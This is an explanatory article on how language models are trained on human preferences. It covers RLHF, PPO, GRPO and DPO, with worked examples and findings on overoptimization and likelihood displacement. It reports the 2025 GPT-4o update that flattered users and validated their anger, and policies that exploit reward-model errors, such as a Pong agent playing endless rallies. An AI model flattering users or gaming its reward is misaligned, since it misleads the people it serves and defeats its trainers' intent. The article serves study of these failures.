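# RLHF, DPO, IPO, KTO and expert feedback: how language models are trained on human preferences, and which methods can represent groups that disagree

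## What do people supply when a model is trained on their preferences?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which people judge the model's outputs and a training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of what they favored. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) came later and serve the same purpose but use different calculations.

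RLHF, DPO, IPO and KTO are methods for turning human judgments into changes in a model. Expert feedback is often listed with them, but it is a source of judgments from people with relevant professional knowledge. Any of the four methods can use a cardiologist's verdict on an answer about chest pain, for example.

### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model is therefore a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a rule a policy, and write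 $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy π gives to response y on prompt x.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches a model only to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a freshly pretrained model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to predict those responses so that it learns to answer. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it counts only the response. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

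This kind of fine-tuning trains the model to imitate one acceptable answer per prompt, so the model never learns which of its own answers are worse, or how. Preference training instead works on whole responses. The RLHF Book explains in its introduction that this training shows the model both what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid.

### Why developers collect judgments

Developers write down what a good answer is to some extent. OpenAI's public Model Spec, for example, describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things the company considers when it chooses training signals, along with correctness, safety and whether users like the response. But a training procedure needs a number for any response the model might produce, and nobody has a formula that calculates one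 for "helpful" or "tactful".

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, attribute this to tacit knowledge, meaning that people weigh subtle tradeoffs they cannot put into words but recognize acceptable behavior when they see it. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the RLHF Book, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

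That holds less well as tasks get harder. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Judgments can stand in for a definition of quality only when the rater (the person who judges outputs for training) can recognize quality, which is the main reason to pay for experts.

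### The forms feedback takes

| Form | What the rater does | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two responses | Which one won | By how much, why, and whether either was any good |
| Ranking | Puts several responses in order | The winner of every pair among them | The size of the gaps |
| Good/bad label | Marks a single response up or down | Whether it met the rater's standard | What that standard was, and which of two good responses is better |
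| Rating scale | Gives a response a number, say 1 to 5 | A degree of quality | What a 4 means to this particular rater |
| Written criticism | Explains what is right or wrong | Reasons | A number that training can use directly |
| Demonstration | Writes a good response | One response worth giving | How other responses compare with it |

People usually supply pairwise choices. A rater compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the responses and the choice together form a preference pair. As Lambert points out, "preferred" means only better than the other response shown, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but its researchers reduced each answer to a win or loss before training.

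Rankings are mostly a quick way to collect pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Ordering nine texts takes more attention than choosing between two, a burden that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes.

Whether rating one response is easier than comparing two depends on the kind of rating. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports the common assumption that people find comparisons easier than absolute scores. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) says that ratings can be cheaper and easier. Both can be right, because a thumbs-up requires reading only one response, while scoring consistently out of 10 requires a stable personal scale, and raters' scales differ. A rater who sees only one response also has nothing to compare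 it with, so individual ratings distinguish poorly between outputs of similar quality, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) observes.

Good/bad labels have a large practical advantage because ordinary users supply them for free, but these labels have their own bias. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update within days. The training had included a new signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which recorded whether people liked a response but not whether it was good for them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

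Written criticism gives the most information per judgment, but it takes raters about three times as long as choosing between responses, according to work cited in *RLHF Deciphered*. It is also awkward to turn into a training signal. An easier compromise is to ask raters to explain each choice in a sentence or two. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls these short reasons the easiest written feedback to collect, because a rater who has just compared two responses already knows why one is better.

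These forms of feedback overlap in practice. A rater who corrects a response also produces a preference pair, with the corrected version as the preferred one. A developer with 1-to-5 ratings can pair the top-rated response with a lower-rated one. Some platforms collect several forms at once. On the French government's chatbot comparison site, which *compar:IA* (2026) describes, users can react to single messages and also vote for one of two whole conversations. Converting one form into another can discard information, and it cannot add information that the rater was never asked for.

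### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is a win and a loss, and most training procedures need something more graded. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that each response y has a score r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring a to b depends only on the difference between their scores:

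$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance that a rater picks a is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, and equal scores would give 0.5.

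Developers use the formula to find the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. In RLHF, those scores come from a reward model, a second model trained to give any response a single number.

RLHF and DPO both assume that a response that wins more often is better by a larger margin. The Bradley–Terry model uses this assumption to infer strength of preference from data that doesn't record it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that a response can win often without being much better. Fixing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice might each win nearly every comparison, and the model would then count them as equally large improvements. Whitfill and Slocum also note that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to observe. Any strength of preference in the fitted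 scores must therefore come from patterns across many different prompts.

### Staying close to the starting point

Preference training starts from a model that already works, usually one produced by supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The judgments cover a tiny share of the responses a model could give, and a policy optimized for high scores without constraint can start producing responses for which the scores are meaningless. Lambert's *Regularization* lists some examples: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong.

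The usual restraint is a charge for moving away from the reference policy. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows fastest when the new policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy considered unlikely. Suppose there are only two possible responses, a and b, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. A trained policy with 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. Moving all the probability to a gives 1.61. Moving it all to b gives only 0.22, because the reference policy leaned that way to begin with. (Swapping the two policies in the formula turns the 0.38 into 0.33. People in the field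 often speak of "KL distance", but a true distance would be the same in both directions.)

The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by a number β that the developer chooses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Halpern and colleagues write the penalty with 1/β instead, so in their formulas a larger β lets the policy move further away.

### Old responses and fresh ones

Training procedures also differ in which model writes the responses being judged. In offline training, the dataset is fixed beforehand, and the model learns from responses written by an earlier version of itself or by a different model. In online training, the current model writes new responses as it changes, and these are then judged or scored.

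Training can also fall between offline and online. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one copy of a model to write responses while another copy trains, and varies the number of training steps between updates to the writing copy. Training is fully online if the writing copy is updated after every step and offline if it is never updated. The paper also tests intervals of 5, 10 and 100 steps. DPO's inventors designed it for offline use, but it runs at any of these settings.

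Fully online training needs new scores at every step, which is faster than people can supply them. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as lasting about six weeks, with data delivered weekly. The scores therefore usually come from a reward model, or from an automatic check where one exists, as with the final answer to a math problem. Any human judgments behind these scores were made earlier, about different texts.

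### Sixty against forty

A small example that can be worked out by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Someone writes to a chatbot in a panic about a presentation the next day, a prompt that the RLHF Book uses to illustrate style. Suppose there are only two possible responses. Response *a* is warm and reassuring, while response *b* bluntly tells the person to practice, sleep and stop overthinking it. The reference policy produces *a* with probability 0.2 and *b* with probability 0.8. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer *a* and 40 prefer *b*.

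These 100 people are more divided than usual. Two of them picked at random would agree only about 52% of the time, while Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The accounts of RLHF, DPO, IPO and KTO below give the policy each method would produce here if training reached its exact optimum, with no limit from network size or the amount of data. Real training runs fall short of that optimum, but it shows which policy each method trains the model toward.

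The 60/40 split could mean two things. Response a may be better, and 40 people misjudged it or clicked carelessly. Or those 40 people may prefer blunt advice and would say so again tomorrow. The dataset looks the same in both cases. Standard methods assume the first explanation. Halpern and colleagues describe them as treating raters as interchangeable and conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one shared truth.

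For each method, we need to know how it uses data like this and how it treats the preferences of the 40 raters in the minority. A policy that chose response a with probability 0.6 would match the split among the raters. A policy that always chose a would never give the 40 the response they preferred, even though their votes were in the data.

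## How does RLHF turn comparisons into a trained model?

RLHF has two training stages. Developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy, which is the language model itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### From backflips to chatbots

The two-stage design goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning on such tasks can take thousands of hours of play or movement, far more than anyone could watch and score. The researchers therefore asked people about less than 1% of the behavior and fitted a model that predicted their answers for the rest. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a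 task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip, typically in 3 to 5 seconds. After 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the task's real score. The Atari results were less consistent. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the program playing Q*bert never beat the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no scoring formula existed, by making 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour.

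*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In an earlier project of this kind, raters had favored summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters closely, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The raters came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. The published dataset contains 64,832 of their comparisons. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The researchers said openly that they defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired raters to apply that judgment at scale.

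The resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the rate was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length cut their preference rate by about 5 points.

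InstructGPT extended the method from one task to many kinds of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them partly for agreement with the researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. To save money, the researchers assigned most comparisons to only one rater each. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Raters who had contributed no training data favored InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same vendors, so this is weak evidence of what other people would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned to a specific group of raters and to the researchers who wrote the raters'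 instructions.

### Fitting the reward model

Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned language model. They remove the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and substitute one that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for a prompt x and a response y. The symbol θ stands for all the parameters of the reward model. Training adjusts them to minimize this loss:

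$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

D is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice, so minimizing the loss makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for a comparison is 0.31 if the winner's score is one point higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is one point lower.

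In the example of the panicked speaker, 60 raters chose the warm response a and 40 chose the blunt response b. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and it is smallest when σ(gap) = 0.6, which gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The 40 dissenting votes affect the scores only by keeping this gap small. If all 100 raters had chosen a, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

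Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Comparisons drawn from a single ranking overlap heavily, and shuffling them all together made the reward model overfit in one pass through the data. The researchers fixed this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update. To test how well the reward model predicts the choices of new raters, they split the raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% by raters in the group left out, not far below the rate at which the raters agreed with one another.

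### Training the policy on the scores

The second stage needs prompts but no further human judgments. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here. The policy writes a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

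P is the collection of prompts, and y ∼ π(· | x) means that the current policy π wrote the response. The first term is the average score of its responses. The second is the KL penalty, where β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In practice, the software subtracts β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from the score of each sampled response. This lowers the score of a response that has become much more likely than it was at the start, and the average of these deductions is the penalty in the formula.

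The penalty keeps responses within the range that the reward model can judge. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it also discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of response. But it didn't preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. InstructGPT got worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues found that a larger β never fully restored the lost performance. Mixing in some ordinary pretraining on text worked better.

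### PPO and GRPO

A score of 2 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one, so reinforcement learning algorithms compare each score with the score expected on that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for both the Reddit summaries and InstructGPT, gets the expected score from a value model, a separate network trained alongside the policy to predict the final score from the prompt and the tokens written so far. Stiennon and colleagues made their value model the same size as the policy and started it as a copy of the reward model. Training therefore requires running four large networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model.

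The KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model, and PPO also limits how far the policy moves on each batch of responses. For each token, it tracks the ratio between the new probability and the probability when the policy wrote the batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) explains that clipping this ratio removes the incentive to move it outside a chosen range. The summarization experiments in *REBEL* (2024) used a range of 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, raising the probability of a good token from 0.10 to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't improve the objective any more until the next batch.

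Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value model. This saves a good deal of memory, since the value model is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO samples a batch of G responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the others, using a formula that *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out:

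$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of response i, $r_i$ is its score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all G scores. The "group" in the name is this batch of responses, not a group of people. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the scores. It also tends to need more responses per prompt, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because each response is compared only with the others in its batch. If they all get the same score, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty moves the policy. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) skips such batches.

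Dividing by the standard deviation can hide how much raters disagree. Take a batch with one warm response, scored 0.41, and four blunt ones, scored 0. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the warm response gets an advantage of 2 and each blunt one gets −0.5. If 99 of the 100 raters had preferred the warm response, its score would be 4.6 points higher than the blunt one's instead of 0.41, but the advantages would still be 2 and −0.5. The division removes the size of the gap, which was the only information about how divided the raters were. Subtracting the mean without dividing would preserve it. GRPO in this form therefore does not exactly maximize the objective above, and the optimum worked out next is the optimum of that objective.

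### How β turns 60/40 into near-certainty

The best possible policy for a given reward model has a simple formula. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

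Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. (DPO uses the same formula in reverse, to read scores off a policy.)

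With two responses, Z drops out of the odds. The reference policy's odds of a to b are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the score gap is ln 1.5, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = 0.25 \times e^{(\ln 1.5)/\beta} = 0.25 \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

| β | Odds of a to b | Probability of the warm response, a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 0.226 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 831 | 0.999 |

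The raters' votes are the same in every row. At β = 1, the policy still mostly gives the blunt response that 60 of the 100 raters rejected, because the reference policy favored it. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the majority's preferred response by 1.5 ten times, as if ten panels had each split 60/40, and the policy gives the blunt response that the other 40 raters preferred about 6% of the time. At β = 0.05, the value used for PPO in the *REBEL* experiments, the policy almost never gives the blunt response.

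A β of about 0.226 reproduces the 60/40 split, but only because this reference policy started at 0.2 and 0.8. From an even start, β would have to be 1. Developers tend to choose β for stable training and good test results, but their choice also affects how close the model comes to always giving the answer that a modest majority preferred. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because a million raters split 60/40 produce the same reward gap of 0.41 as a hundred.

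### When higher scores stop meaning better responses

The explanation so far assumes that the reward model matches its raters' preferences exactly. A real reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and makes errors, so training the policy to raise its scores also trains the policy to exploit those errors. Researchers call this overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues observed it by training a series of summarizers with smaller and smaller KL penalties and having people judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

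Human judgments are too expensive for mapping this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized policies against them. Since the gold model could score any response, they could follow the true score throughout. It rose and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the true score fitted the curve

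$$R(d) = d\,(p - q \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant p describes the early gains, and q describes how quickly errors eat into them. Larger reward models had a smaller q, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

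In these experiments, the KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but the true score at any given distance was the same with or without it, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. In earlier work, when Christiano and colleagues used comparisons only from the beginning of training, their program for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless repetitive rallies.

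Overoptimization is still an active research problem, and recent work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed scores, that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the dataset: a smaller allowance wastes data, and a larger one invites overoptimization. Logarithms grow slowly, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

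They tested the prediction over that range, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The results clearly rule out improvement proportional to M or √M, but they distinguish much less sharply between √(log M) and log M, which fit about equally well for the smallest reward model. The experiments picked or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one, so the rule remains untested in a full RLHF run.

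Aouad and colleagues saw the same pattern in tests where they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, which is close to the share of dissenters in the 60/40 example. But every reversed label in their experiment is a mistake, because each response has one true score, whereas the 40 raters who want blunt advice may really prefer it.

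## How does DPO drop the reward model, and what does IPO correct?

RLHF's second stage searches for a policy whose formula is already known. The formula is impractical to use because its normalizing term, Z, is a sum over every response the model could write, and there are far too many to add up. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to eliminate Z. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

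### Solving for the score

The derivation turns the formula for the best policy π\* around, so that it gives the score r of a response y to prompt x:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term depends only on the prompt. The second measures how much more likely the best policy makes the response than the reference policy did. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels:

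$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right)$$

We can check this with the example of the panicked speaker. At β = 0.1, RLHF's best policy raises the probability of the warm response, a, from 0.2 to 0.935 and lowers that of the blunt response, b, from 0.8 to 0.065. The two terms are 0.1 × ln(0.935/0.2) = 0.154 and 0.1 × ln(0.065/0.8) = −0.251. Their difference is 0.405, and σ(0.405) is 0.6, the share of raters who chose a.

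No reward model appears in this formula, only two policies. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of π\* and adjusts its parameters θ until the raters' recorded choices are as probable as possible. The quantity that stands in for the score is

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Researchers call it the implicit reward, and the subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to it. The loss is the one that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output:

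$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response in each pair and $y_l$ the rejected one.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a score in this form can represent the same preferences and best policies as a separate reward model. Any reward function can be put in this form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The proof assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities, and this assumption matters a good deal.

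DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. PPO needs four large networks, and the policy has to write new responses throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and it calculates the probabilities of responses already in the dataset. Ideally the reference policy wrote those responses, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

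### What each update does

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters changes the loss fastest. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket at the end raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight in front scales this update. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, and close to 0 when it has a much lower one.

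When 60 raters choose a and 40 choose b, DPO's weights limit how far training favors a. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. The 60 comparisons that a won have a total weight of 30 and increase the gap between the two rewards. The other 40 have a total weight of 20 and reduce it, so on balance the gap grows. As it grows, the 60 lose weight and the 40 gain it. When the gap reaches 0.41, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, both totals are 24, and the gap stops growing. If every comparison kept the same weight, the gap would grow forever. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weighting and found that it could make the model's text degenerate.

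### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

DPO's implicit reward gap of 0.41 equals the gap that RLHF's reward model learns from the same votes. If both methods reach their optimum, they therefore produce the same policy at every β. At β = 0.1, for example, both give the warm response a probability of 0.94, so switching from RLHF to DPO makes no difference to the 40 raters who wanted blunt advice.

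DPO and RLHF can share an optimum even when human preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods have the same optimum whenever some finite set of scores fits the comparisons best, even if that fit is poor. An incorrect Bradley–Terry assumption then affects both methods in the same way.

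But the agreement also depends on four other conditions, which real training runs routinely break. Finite scores must exist, and they don't when raters are unanimous. The policy must be able to assign any set of probabilities to responses. The comparisons must cover the responses that the policy could give. Finally, training must reach the optimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the optimum and does nothing to restrain the policy during training.

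### Only the ratio counts

Suppose the model can also answer the panicked speaker with a joke, c, and that the reference policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.18, 0.72 and 0.10. No rater sees the joke. The odds of a to b are still 0.25, so at β = 0.1 DPO's target odds are still about 14.4. A policy with probabilities of 0.84, 0.06 and 0.10 has those odds, and so does one with 0.0935, 0.0065 and 0.90. The DPO loss is the same for both, although the second policy tells jokes nine times out of ten and gives the preferred response, a, about half as often as before training.

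Once the reward model has scored the joke, RLHF has only one optimum here, because its KL penalty counts every response the policy generates, including those that no rater compared. Raheja and Pochhi summarize a theoretical result that rests on this difference. Offline methods such as DPO need data covering whatever any candidate policy might generate, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the best policy would generate. Sparse data can still harm online RLHF, because its reward model has to extrapolate the joke's score. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) finds that PPO and DPO can both overoptimize on a fixed dataset, and that the KL penalty doesn't prevent it.

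A real network can't set the probability of each response separately, because all of them depend on the same parameters. Lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers that of similar responses, which may include the preferred one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred response becomes less likely than it was at the start of training, even though the loss falls as intended and the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

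They reproduced it in a very simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to reply with a single token saying whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one prompt with one preference pair, and repeated this with ten different prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point. This did little harm, because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The outcome was worse when the two tokens meant nearly the same thing. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

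This happens because the network stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and the DPO update makes tokens more likely if their vectors point in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, which here is their negative meaning, so the result can point toward words that are unrelated to "No" or even opposite to it.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that estimates how much a given pair will contribute to the problem:

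$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

Here $h_w$ is the sum of the vectors the network computes as it reads each token of the preferred response, and $h_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two sums are long and point the same way. A high score means that the model processes the two responses similarly.

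Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test made up of such requests, dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability away from the preferred refusals and onto harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a loss term that rewards the preferred response directly.

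Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also traces the fall to similar responses, and plots a run in which the preferred response's probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's probability fell throughout. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on DPO's tendency to push both probabilities toward zero. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

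Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that as DPO's loss approaches the lowest value any predictor could reach, the policy comes to shift the odds toward the majority's choice in as many pairs as possible. They add that this does not prove that the responses are better, because both responses in a pair can still become less likely.

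### When the model cannot fit the scores

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can go wrong even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Likelihood displacement may therefore be more than a side effect of how training updates the parameters.

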